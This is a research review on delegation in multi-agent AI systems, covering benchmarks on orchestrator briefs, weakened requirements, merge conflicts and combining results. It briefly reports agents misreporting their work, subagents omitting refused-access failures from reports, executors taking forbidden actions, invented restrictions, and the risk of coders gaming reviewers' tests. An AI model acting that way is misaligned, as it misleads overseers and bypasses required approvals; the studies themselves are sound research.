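AppSci-Bench tests whether a model can build a working AI agent for a business. Another model plays the customer, who starts with a rough description and gives details only when asked. In the benchmark's own setup, an orchestrator interviews the customer and a subagent writes the code. The subagent sees only the orchestrator's brief and any files in a shared workspace.

For three of the seven tasks, the finished program has to read attached documents. According to the orchestrator's standing instructions, the contents of each attachment arrive in a field called `file_data`. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 was the orchestrator, and the task was to build a program that finds policy violations in documents. It told the subagent that the "document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the field's name, and its code tried `content`, `data` and `b64`.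 The attachments had no such fields, so the finished program never read the document it had to check, and it scored 0.37 out of 1. In another run of the same task, the orchestrator told the subagent to decode the "file data", and the program scored 0.50.

Srivastava and colleagues checked whether each program handled the attachment field correctly. They also checked the fields that some programs must use in their answers, whose names the customer supplies on request. They assigned each failure to one of three causes:

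- a hand-off loss, if the orchestrator had the name but never sent it to a subagent
- a gap in the orchestrator's questions, if it never obtained the name
- a coding error, if the orchestrator sent the name and the subagent still got it wrong.

Hand-off loss affected 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%). Only 126 builds had attachments to read, so 29 of 126 (23.0%) is a better measure of how often the name was lost when it was needed. Each of the seven models had 18 builds with attachments. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 builds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 and gpt-oss-120b in 8.

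The answer fields failed in 25 builds, but none of these failures was a hand-off loss. In 19 the orchestrator had not asked the customer for the names, and in 6 the subagent made a coding error. Orchestrators seem to have passed on the names they had asked for but lost `file_data`, which was in their general instructions from the start. The results by task fit this explanation. Only 1 of 42 builds lost `file_data` on the customer-calls task, where the specification repeats the name, compared with 24 of 42 on the policy task, where it does not.

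On the policy task, builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, and the rest averaged 0.44. The lost name probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because weaker models lost it more often and would have written worse programs anyway.

The 9.9% is a lower bound. If the orchestrator sent the name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counted the failure as a coding error. The audit also checked only exact names, so it would miss any business rule or customer answer that the orchestrator left out, since a simple search of the code can't reveal those omissions.

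Srivastava and colleagues also ran three of the models in Claude Code or Codex, and there the programs never failed to read attachments. In those products, the agent that writes the code can read the interface specification directly from a file. The researchers plan to give their subagent the same file but have not tested this. It should remove the error, because the subagent would copy the exact name from the file instead of depending on the orchestrator's wording. In terms of the data processing argument, the brief would no longer be the subagent's only source.

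A file can't include details that the orchestrator never learned. Opus 5 obtained 65% of the relevant details from the customer, more than any other model, while people doing the same job obtained 83%. When Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were given all the specifications at the start, overall scores rose by 7 to 20 percentage points in four comparisons, but the researchers did not test whether the gains could be due to chance.

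### Deciding what each subagent needs

AppSci-Bench's audit depends on a few field names, whereas *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models divide a larger set of facts among several subagents. Each of the 110 scenarios has two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role everything it needs and nothing else. One piece is a distractor, usually advice on writing prompts, which might help the orchestrator but not any subagent.

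In one version of each scenario, the 33 models listed the pieces that each role should get. In the other, they wrote the actual briefs, which a program checked for phrases distinctive to each piece. An answer passed only if it had no omissions or extras. On average, models passed 17.2% of the time across both versions, and GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%.

These pass rates combine lost context with unnecessary context. Coverage and precision figures from the same benchmark separate the two. For the written briefs, they give:

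| Model | Scenarios passed | Needed items omitted | Included items the role did not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.1% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.6% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.4% | 42.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.0% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9% | 51.6% | 18.4% |
| Mean of all 33 | 15.8% | 19.8% | 9.8% |

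Opus 4.8 passed far fewer scenarios than GPT-5.5, mainly because it included more unnecessary information. It omitted slightly less than GPT-5.5, and its subagents would usually have had the information they needed, so its low pass rate is a poor measure of lost context.

When models only listed the pieces, they sent an average of 2.2 per scenario to roles that did not need them, and 0.7 of these were the distractor. GPT-5.5 sent an average of 0.49 and almost never sent the distractor. The paper prints these counts per scenario as percentages (217.9% and 49.1%). Some of the extra pieces are harmless, but a coder who receives the private tests meant for a reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

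Models were especially likely to omit background that several roles shared. Depending on the arrangement, they left it out for 12% to 39% of the roles that produce work and 17% to 45% of the roles that review it. The January closure, for example, matters to the reservation service, the guest pages and possibly the payments, but is not obviously part of any one job. Models also mixed up similar instructions. In one arrangement, a planning group and a coding group each write a file, and models sent the instructions for passing on these files to the wrong roles at rates of 24% and 27%. Some briefs put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where a role would see it only after opening the file.

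The scoring can make omissions look more common than they are, because a good paraphrase may not contain enough of the original phrases. This may explain part of Sonnet 5's result, since it omitted only 5.6% of needed items when it listed them. It does not explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which omitted about 36% in both versions. Sun and colleagues also did not run any subagents on the briefs, so the results do not show how much damage an omission would cause. On the other hand, the models had all the material in one short prompt and were explicitly told to give each role only what it needed, so an orchestrator late in a long project would have a harder job.

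### Guesses in the brief, silence in the report

An orchestrator can also make a brief wrong by adding something to it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators lists of items to look up through subagents that could search the web. One list included *The Night We Met*, a novel published in 2026. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, which is the correct year for the song but not for the novel on the list.

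GPT-5 often specified what kind of work a title referred to, although this information was not in the request. When it had to delegate, these additions were right 93% of the time for books published before its training data ended and 6% of the time for later books. It also guessed when it searched the web itself, and for the later books its first query was right in 63% of those cases.

A wrong guess also does less damage when one agent does everything, because the same agent makes the guess and sees the search results. A subagent sees the results but receives the guess as an instruction rather than as a guess. In another run, GPT-5 told its subagent to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*, but that is a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 accepted this as the answer.

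Subagents also left important information out of their reports. When a website refused access to a page, the subagent often didn't report this to the orchestrator, which could then send another subagent to the same site. On items where a site refused access, single agents got 73% right, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate. Some of that gap may come from differences between the items rather than from the missing reports. The four models in this study date from 2025, but guesses can turn into instructions even when a model isn't weak, because making a plausible guess about the wrong thing requires considerable knowledge.

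### Requirements that stop binding

An orchestrator can pass on a fact but word it too weakly for the subagent to act on it. Suppose the brief for the reservation service mentions that the hotel "tends to close in early January, which the owner can confirm later". A subagent given this brief could reasonably accept bookings for those weeks.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied hand-offs in invented office tasks, such as sending a summary to a vendor when the required security approval is missing. A reviewer with the full record first identifies the missing approval. A model then writes a hand-off, and an executor that cannot see the full record chooses an action. The reviewer identified the problem correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any failure came after that step.

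Four measures follow the requirement through the hand-off:

- Preservation means that the hand-off still makes the action conditional on resolving the problem.
- Deactivation means that the hand-off has weakened or dropped this condition, for example by calling the approval a formality.
- Completeness means that the hand-off includes the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it and a safe alternative.
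- Forbidden action means that the executor chooses something the original record prohibits.

The researchers varied how the model wrote the hand-off. When the model passed the requirement on directly, every hand-off preserved it and no executor took a forbidden action.

| Change to the hand-off | Deactivation | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing it through several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
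| Leaving the approval for a later agent to deal with ("ownership deferral") | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeating that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitting the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing a similar case that went ahead | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressing it but keeping a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |

Compression deactivated more requirements than ownership deferral did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. An executor that receives a vague record may still be cautious, while one that is given responsibility for the approval has more reason to go ahead. A correct final action is therefore weak evidence that the hand-off was good.

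These percentages do not estimate how often requirements weaken in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the hand-off. They also told executors that the hand-off was authoritative and that a caveat alone was no reason to stop, so an executor was likely to take a forbidden action once the hand-off had turned a requirement into a caveat. All the stages of compression took place within a single model response, not between separate agents. A test with separate agents in two software frameworks produced similar results, but it had only eight runs per condition in each framework.

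The repair experiment shows more clearly what the executors were missing. The researchers ran 64 hand-offs, nearly all of them damaged, through two executor setups, and 85.2% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. After they added the stop instruction, the condition, the responsible person and the safe alternative to the hand-offs, none of the runs did. Executors recognised the problem in 99.2% of the runs, up from 6.2%. The repair also changed the recommended action in the hand-off, which made the executor's choice easier.

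A separate test added one element at a time to the hand-off. With nothing added, executors took a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the unmet condition, a missing approval, lowered this to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop lowered it to zero.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found a similar pattern with privacy. Their scenarios contain facts that an agent needs and rules about who may see other, sensitive facts. They scored how well each rule survived summarisation, from 0 for absent to 1 for intact, with partial credit for rules that were paraphrased or weakened. Rules scored about 0.80 in ordinary summaries and 0.57 in summaries limited to 25 words, while the useful facts survived almost completely in both. These results give some experimental support to Anthropic's warning, mentioned earlier, that summaries lose instructions about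 what not to do.

The opposite error, inventing a rule, also occurs, though less often. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for rules that an agent had made up when summarising its own work. Restrictions with no basis in the record appeared in 1.2% of one open model's summaries and 2.4% of another's. Permissions with no basis appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. These summaries were passed from an agent to its later self, but an orchestrator could make the same mistake when briefing a subagent.

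### How much context to pass on

An orchestrator could avoid leaving things out of a brief by sending its whole context. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two alternatives on 50 tasks from GAIA, the set of questions used to test Magentic-One. In the first version, subagents received only an instruction. In the second, they also received the orchestrator's whole context, much like a fork in Claude Code. In the third, the orchestrator selected the relevant parts of its context to send. The subagents' model and tools were the same in all three.

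| Context passed on | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Printed average | Average implied by the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.47% | 81.48% | 75.00% | 86% | 84% |
| All | 94.74% | 77.78% | 75.00% | 84% | 84% |
| Selected | 100.00% | 88.89% | 75.00% | 96% | 92% |

The printed averages do not match the scores by level. Those scores are consistent with 19, 27 and 4 tasks at the three levels, which gives 42 correct answers out of 50 with no context, 42 with full context and 46 with selected context. Selected context still did best, but its four-task lead could easily be chance.

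Ruan and colleagues suggest that subagents given no context lacked important details from earlier steps, while those given all of it had too much irrelevant material. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that models can do better work from a short note than from a long history. But the result depends on the orchestrator choosing well what to pass on. An orchestrator that omits a third of what its subagents need, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in PerspectiveGap, might do better to send everything.

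### Do stronger models lose less?

AppSci-Bench provides the clearest evidence that better models lose less in a hand-off. The field name was lost in 8 of 18 builds with gpt-oss-120b and in none with Opus 5 or Kimi K3. Each model's sample is small, and even no losses in 18 builds is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The trend across all seven models is more convincing than any one comparison. The error disappeared while the brief-writing setup stayed the same, which counts against a strong version of the MAST conjecture that better models won't be enough.

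Srivastava and colleagues suspect that Opus 5 still loses other context in their setup with a coding subagent, because it scored lower there than in Claude Code. However, it scored lower only when told to improve its program against its own tests (44.7% compared with 59.1%). Without those instructions, it scored slightly higher with the coding subagent (55.7% compared with 51.7%). Claude Code also used more computing resources in the comparison where it scored higher, so these scores are poor evidence that other context is lost.

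In PerspectiveGap, weak models omitted up to half of what their subagents needed, and most of the strongest omitted about 5% to 7% in written briefs. Newer models in the stronger group were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 omitted 4.4%, GPT-5.5 omitted 7.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted 5.2%. Some of these apparent omissions may be paraphrases, or reasonable disagreements with an answer key that the researchers wrote and checked themselves. The rest could still matter in a large project, where a brief may need to contain hundreds of facts.

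Capability seems to matter less for keeping requirements binding. Across all conditions in the main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro deactivated 65% of requirements with reasoning on and 70% with it off, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B deactivated 25%. In separate runs, GPT-5.4 deactivated 3% without reasoning and 18% with it. These differences probably depend more on how each developer trained its model than on general ability.

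Stronger models are better at passing on an exact detail they already have. There is less evidence that they are better at judging what another agent needs to know, or at marking a guess as a guess. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models in *Lost in Delegation* when working alone, but it also added the most detail to its briefs.

### Which remedies work?

General advice to write better briefs has had little effect. The orchestrator in AppSci-Bench already had instructions to give clear task descriptions and include relevant context. In PerspectiveGap, asking three small models to note what each subagent needed before they wrote the briefs did not raise any model's pass rate. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of 30 scenarios at medium reasoning effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort, a difference of three scenarios if each counted once.

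With one worked example, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 80 percentage points on ten scenarios with two roles and 30 points on ten with three roles, but little or nothing on scenarios with five roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini passed none of these scenarios, with or without examples.

Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report any page they could not open. On questions about economic growth, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 when it had to delegate and from 0.43 to 0.51 when delegation was optional. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62 in the same two conditions. With only 30 prompts per condition, all four changes could be noise. Even if GPT-5's gains were real, its accuracy remained far below the 0.89 it achieved working alone.

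More specific changes have worked better. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in an agent's instructions with one explaining where such requirements come from. The share of summaries containing made-up restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new kinds of task. Agents still requested necessary approvals about as often, so they had not simply become less careful.

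Privacy rules also need explicit wording. When a hand-off used a vague phrase such as "use discretion", the next agent revealed the sensitive fact in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini, 50% with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38% with Qwen3-32B. With an explicit rule, the rate was below 15% for all three. A separate field listing who could see each fact reduced leaks to 0 of 48 for each of the two models in the main tests. When Wang and colleagues put the wrong people on the list, the fact leaked in 44 of 48 cases.

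Another approach is to leave the hand-off unchanged and make the receiving agent more careful. In the experiment on weakened requirements, telling this agent to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and a stricter instruction eliminated them. The check protects against one bad action, but 95.3% of the hand-offs still presented the requirement as optional, so any agent that later used them without the same check would face the same risk.

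Another option is to train the orchestrator. Ruan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to direct subagents running on Gemini 3 Flash, and the system got 57.0% of GAIA tasks right. After they trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash orchestrating, the score rose to 68.5%. With Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator, it was 80.0%. Better briefs may explain only part of the gain from training, since the trained model also made 56% more attempts and nearly doubled the cost per task.

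The most successful repairs restored a weakened requirement or listed who could see a fact, using content from the researchers' answer keys. A real orchestrator would have to supply that content itself. If it has not recognised the January closure as a requirement, it will leave the field for requirements empty. The last row of the table on weakened requirements gives the best evidence that fixed fields help without an answer key. When the model had to keep those fields while compressing a hand-off, it deactivated 27.8% of requirements instead of 97.2%, and no executor took a forbidden action.

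## Experiments on dividing work and combining the results

The finished parts of a task may not work together even if each subagent had a complete brief. Two subagents can change the same code in incompatible ways, or each can leave a needed piece for the other to supply. The orchestrator can also combine correct results wrongly. Most experiments on these problems use peers with no orchestrator. Their results may not fully apply to delegation, because an orchestrator has access to every subagent's task, whereas a peer may have access only to its own. One recent benchmark ran the same tasks with and without an orchestrator, which gives some idea of how far the peer results apply.

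### Changes that clash and changes that merge cleanly

Programmers who work in parallel usually edit separate copies of a program and combine them with Git, a tool that tracks changes. If two of them change the same lines, Git can't determine which version to keep, so it reports a textual merge conflict for someone to resolve. In a semantic conflict, the two changes merge without warning, but the combined program doesn't work correctly.

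Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping a temporary copy of each price, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes the copy when the price changes. A second agent, working from the original program, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Each change works on its own. After the merge, a user looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100 because the new function doesn't delete the temporary copy. The agents edited different functions, so Git reported no conflict. The hotel's two readings of a departure date are the same kind of conflict.

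Xia and colleagues measured semantic conflicts between peers that could not see each other's work. They ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined, and counted a test only if it failed on the combination but on neither change alone. In one set of tasks, a script altered functions from Django, a widely used web framework, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old versions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, which the design nearly guaranteed because GPT-5.5 had no way to learn about the change.

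In 834 runs on 417 pairs of real changes to Django, the result was almost the opposite, with only one semantic conflict. But Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted the original versions of these changes, and the researchers had excluded pairs whose original versions conflicted textually. Neither figure shows how often semantic conflicts occur in everyday parallel work.

### Pairs of coding agents

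*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of peer agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task consists of two compatible features that usually affect the same code. Each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the project. The agents can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. A program then merges their code, repairing simple conflicts where it can, and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

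| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of solved tasks. Across all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents, although the average drop reported in the abstract is 30%.

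In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every agent brought its own feature, success would have fallen somewhat even without coordination problems, because more features had to work. For example, if each feature worked independently 83% of the time, two would both work about 69% of the time, three would all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The observed rates for three and four agents are lower than this, so the additional features probably explain only part of the decline.

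Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly described the code it was writing, but the other worked as if that code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For instance, one agent reported adding two settings to a function, but the merged code contained only one. In the remaining 26%, communication failed, such as when an agent asked which of two approaches to use and got no answer.

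Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but did not raise the success rate after repairs. With an ordinary Git merge and no repairs, GPT-5's pairs succeeded on 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. After repairs, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The messages were mostly about who would edit which lines. In one run, two agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, while extending a function that groups items in a list. One was adding an option, which should have been off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different values. The other listed it as on in a status message, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

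Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are better at agreeing where to edit than at agreeing what the code should do. But the agents' instructions pushed them in that direction by emphasising the need to prevent merge conflicts and coordinate line by line, with no similar emphasis on default values or behaviour. Different instructions might have led to more useful messages.

### The same tasks with an orchestrator

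An orchestrator could avoid many of these failures by reading both tasks before anyone starts. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on two kinds of task pair in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In complementary pairs, the two parts must use the same interface. A mismatch occurs if, for example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list while the other agent's code expects a set of labelled values. In what the paper calls contradictory pairs, both tasks change the same code in ways that Git can't combine, but a programmer who knows both tasks can write a solution that satisfies them.

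The orchestrator received both tasks and had to give each to a separate subagent without writing any code itself. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the final program satisfied both tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The last two columns are averages for three open models, each tested in both Claude Code and Codex on a larger set.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
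|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two peers in turn, the second starting from the first's code | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two peers at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two peers at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two peers at once, with messages and both task descriptions | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

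On contradictory pairs, Opus 4.8 peers that were unaware of each other did 46 percentage points worse than a single agent, while the orchestrated system did only 4 points (two tasks) worse. The open models lost 41 points as peers and 14 under an orchestrator. On complementary pairs, Opus lost 29 points as peers and 9 under an orchestrator, while the open models lost 19 and 13. Peer experiments therefore greatly overstate how often delegated work will clash, though less so for weaker models and for parts that share an interface.

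Agents seem to benefit more from knowing each other's tasks, which an orchestrator knows from the start, than from being able to exchange messages. For Opus on contradictory pairs, messages raised success only from 16% to 20%, but giving both agents both task descriptions as well raised it to 56%.

The orchestrator also had an easier job than it would on a real project. The researchers gave it two tasks they had already separated, with only one boundary between them, whereas a project with ten parts can have up to 45 boundaries. An orchestrator can have one subagent wait for another, which makes conflicts less likely but loses the time saved by working in parallel.

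The kind of failure depended on how the tasks were related. In 58% of the failed contradictory runs with Opus peers, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no merge of the two passed both sets of tests. Of these runs, 98% had textual conflicts. Among failed complementary runs, 53% merged cleanly and then failed because a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data differed between the halves. When a single agent failed, the cause was an ordinary coding mistake 92% of the time.

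### Duplicated, overwritten and missing work

Few experiments count duplicated or dropped subtasks, and the available rates come mostly from agents working as peers. In one CooperBench run, an agent wrote a pattern to recognise one kind of identifier, including the curly braces around it, and warned its partner not to add the same pattern. The partner added it anyway but left out the braces, and the merged program kept the faulty version.

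When Mediratta and colleagues had Opus peers work in turn, the second agent sometimes replaced the first agent's work instead of extending it. They classed 23% of hand-offs on contradictory task pairs as overwrites, and 5% on complementary pairs. The first agent's task passed its tests in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. Showing the second agent the edit history raised the overall share of overwrites from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that an agent shown the history often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own task. Without the history, it was more likely to treat the same lines as existing behaviour to preserve. An orchestrator that passes on a record of earlier changes should probably also explain their purpose.

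The clearest example of a dropped subtask comes from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), in which Codex rebuilt existing programs from their documentation and hidden tests scored the results. One of these programs runs code written in Lua. An orchestrator wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions are running, but no agent gave them that access. A single agent passed 76 tests that the orchestrated system failed, and 69 of these needed that access.

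This resembles the hotel's missing cancellation page, but here the gap was in the interface itself. The orchestrator had instructions to give every subagent a precise list of files and never let two subagents write the same file. That rule prevents overlapping edits, but it can't ensure that some agent is responsible for everything the parts need from each other. Each setup ran only once, so the result shows how such a gap can arise but not how often. In a separate test with Claude Opus 5.5, two orchestrated runs on one of ten Python libraries left out helper code that the tests needed, while the single agent's run on that library scored much higher.

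In some of Mediratta and colleagues' runs, the agents agreed on a correct joint design, but each left the merging to the other.

### When the pieces are right but the total is wrong

Combining results can fail even when there is no code to merge. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for a calculation among peer agents, with no orchestrator, and asked every agent for the overall answer. They ran 30 tasks in 54 configurations, combining three open models, three ways of communicating and teams of 2 to 100 agents, for a total of 1,620 runs.

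In the simplest kind of task, each agent gets an equal share of a list of random numbers, and the team has to find the largest number in the whole list. An efficient approach is for each agent to send its largest number to one collector, which picks the largest of those and sends the answer back. The agents often found this arrangement without being told to. Harder tasks need data from neighbouring agents, as in a running total, or from all of them, as in sorting the whole list.

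Liu and colleagues mainly measured success rate, the share of agents that submit exactly the right answer, and partial correctness, which gives credit for close answers, such as a number within a set tolerance or a list that is mostly in order. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62.0% and a partial correctness of 88.0%. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that agents gathered information but failed to combine it.

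That interpretation is too strong, because partial correctness measures how close the answer is and not what the agent had received. An agent that has heard from nine of its ten teammates can easily get close to the right number. The logs provide better evidence. In 301 runs that the researchers classified, 153 succeeded, and the failures fell into three overlapping groups:

- In 112 runs (37.2%), an agent answered before it had heard from enough others. One agent on a team of 100 had contacted only 28 of them, and submitted 208 when the answer was 114.
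- In 90 runs (29.9%), the agents gave different final answers.
- In 86 runs (28.6%), the logs confirmed that all the data had arrived, but the answer was still wrong. One agent submitted 619 instead of 620.

In 58% of the 148 unsuccessful runs, agents with all the data combined it wrongly, but answering too early was more common. An orchestrator could make either mistake, but it would avoid most disagreements over the final answer because only it has to give one. It could also avoid many of the arithmetic errors by running a short program on the subagents' results.

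Success rates fell sharply as teams grew. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 61.2% with two agents, 39.9% with ten and 18.1% with 100. But larger teams also had more data in total, which made the problems harder even for a single agent with all of it. A comparison using GPT-OSS-120B was meant to separate these effects by giving one agent all of a team's data. On the simplest tasks, the single agent's success rate fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with 100 agents' worth, while the teams' rate fell from 82.0% to 10.0%. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 never succeeded, while a single agent with the same data succeeded 26.7% of the time.

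The exact size of these gaps is doubtful. The comparison implies that two-agent teams succeeded about 62% of the time across the three levels of difficulty, but the paper's main results report 34.4% for the same model. In both sets of figures, success rates fall as teams grow.

On the hardest tasks, teams did worse when one agent emerged as the collector, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the volume of data that agent had to process. An orchestrator is always the collector, so it could run into the same problem if it asked for raw data. If it asked for summaries instead, it could lose details, as in Chu and Shen's connector example.

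Sometimes the software can't combine the results because it can't read them, as with the formatting errors in AgentVerse described earlier. Besides the general-knowledge and mathematics tests, *MASLab* includes a set of difficult science questions. For these, it reports that 22.34% of failures were formatting errors and 79.66% were wrong answers, which add up to 102%, so at least one figure is wrong. On the general-knowledge questions, AgentVerse fell far behind other methods with the smaller 7B and 14B versions of Qwen-2.5, but not with the larger 32B and 72B versions.

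### Agreeing on interfaces before work starts

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a planning program that gives each agent its own files and sets the order in which their work is merged. The planner is ordinary code rather than a language model, but it does part of an orchestrator's job. In the main test, one agent changes the field for invoice amounts from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, and another writes code that adds up invoices. If the second agent uses the old field, the two changes merge cleanly but the total is wrong.

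Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 runs in which the second agent was warned that a teammate might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 runs with the planner. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in five of five runs with the planner and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five, and neither succeeded without it.

Muku presents this as evidence for planning ahead over warning agents later, but acknowledges that the test does not separate timing from content. The planner told the second agent exactly how the field would change, while the warning was deliberately vague, so a precise warning might have worked as well. The planner also depended on people to list in advance which files and interfaces each task involved, which is often the hardest part. The planner is Muku's own tool, and the test covers one scenario.

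Xia and colleagues' results also suggest that precise information is what matters. In the Django tasks where 105 of 108 runs had failed, 89 of 108 succeeded when a short message described the other change. The message was complete and accurate because the researchers generated it from the script that made the change. An agent that is still working might not yet have settled on its final interface.

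Giving one agent clear ownership of disputed code may also help. When Mediratta and colleagues gave peers both task descriptions, 85% of the conversations about contradictory pairs assigned the disputed code to one agent. Runs that did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Easier tasks may explain some of that difference, since agents would also agree on them more easily. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which resolved the conflict but gave up the division of work.

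According to *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrator translating mathematics into computer-checkable proofs gave three to five subagents separate sets of files before they started work, without being told to. It then merged their changes and checked that the whole project still compiled.

### Messages, merge tools and tests

Ordinary messaging between peers often fails because agents read the messages too late or not at all. Most of Mediratta and colleagues' Opus agents sent a message before they started editing, but recipients never read about a third of the messages and read only 21% to 23% before making their own first edit. Agents tended to check for messages only at the beginning and end of their work. Telling agents to stop and agree on each change raised success from 63% to 71% on complementary pairs, but only from 20% to 22% on contradictory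 pairs. The best version, which gave each agent an inbox, reached 77% on complementary pairs and 32% on contradictory pairs. On the contradictory pairs, it used more than twice as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent.

None of these experiments tested a shared task list like the one in Anthropic's agent teams. Silo-Bench did test shared files. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 31.5% of the time with shared files and 38.9% with direct messages, while Qwen3-Next succeeded 9.5% and 10.5% of the time. A task list might prevent duplicated work better because it records who is doing what, but it would not reveal a task that nobody had listed.

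Repairing conflicts afterwards helped only a little. A small model trained to resolve merge conflicts raised success on contradictory pairs from 14% to 16% for Opus peers unaware of each other. For the open models, it raised the average from 9% to 19%. By then, each agent has built its part around its own assumptions, so resolving the clash may require redesigning both parts.

Testing the combined program could help much more. When a single Opus agent could run the tests for both tasks while it worked, its success on contradictory pairs rose from 62% to 98%. When peers could each run only the tests for their own task, their success rose from 16% to 38%. Their parts worked separately more often but still clashed. Giving the orchestrator the joint tests would have been the most direct test of this remedy for delegated work, but Mediratta and colleagues did not do this. They also let the agents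 run the same tests they used for scoring, so agents that have to write their own tests are unlikely to reach 98%.

Agents' own tests often miss the errors their edits introduce. Lyu and colleagues examined 15 cases in which an edit during an orchestrated run made shared code reject valid input that other features needed. In 14 of them, the agent ran its own tests after the edit, but none included the kind of input that the program now rejected. In one case, an orchestrator rebuilding a compiler added a check that wrongly rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every line that imports another file. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs.

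Single agents made the same kind of mistake in 15 cases, so delegation doesn't explain the errors. But the consequences were sometimes worse with subagents. Two of 30 long runs with subagents ended with a program that could not be built, compared with none of 38 long runs by single agents. Compiling the whole project after each merge would catch these build failures, but catching the rejected imports would require a test program that imports another file.

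## Comparisons of orchestrated systems with a single agent

Researchers can measure the net effect of delegation by giving the same task to a single agent and to an orchestrated system, with the same model, tools and amount of computing, and comparing their scores. This is more direct than counting failures, because a lost fact or a clash between two parts may be repaired later, and delegation also has benefits. If the scores are equal, delegation may have had no effect, or its harms and benefits may have cancelled out.

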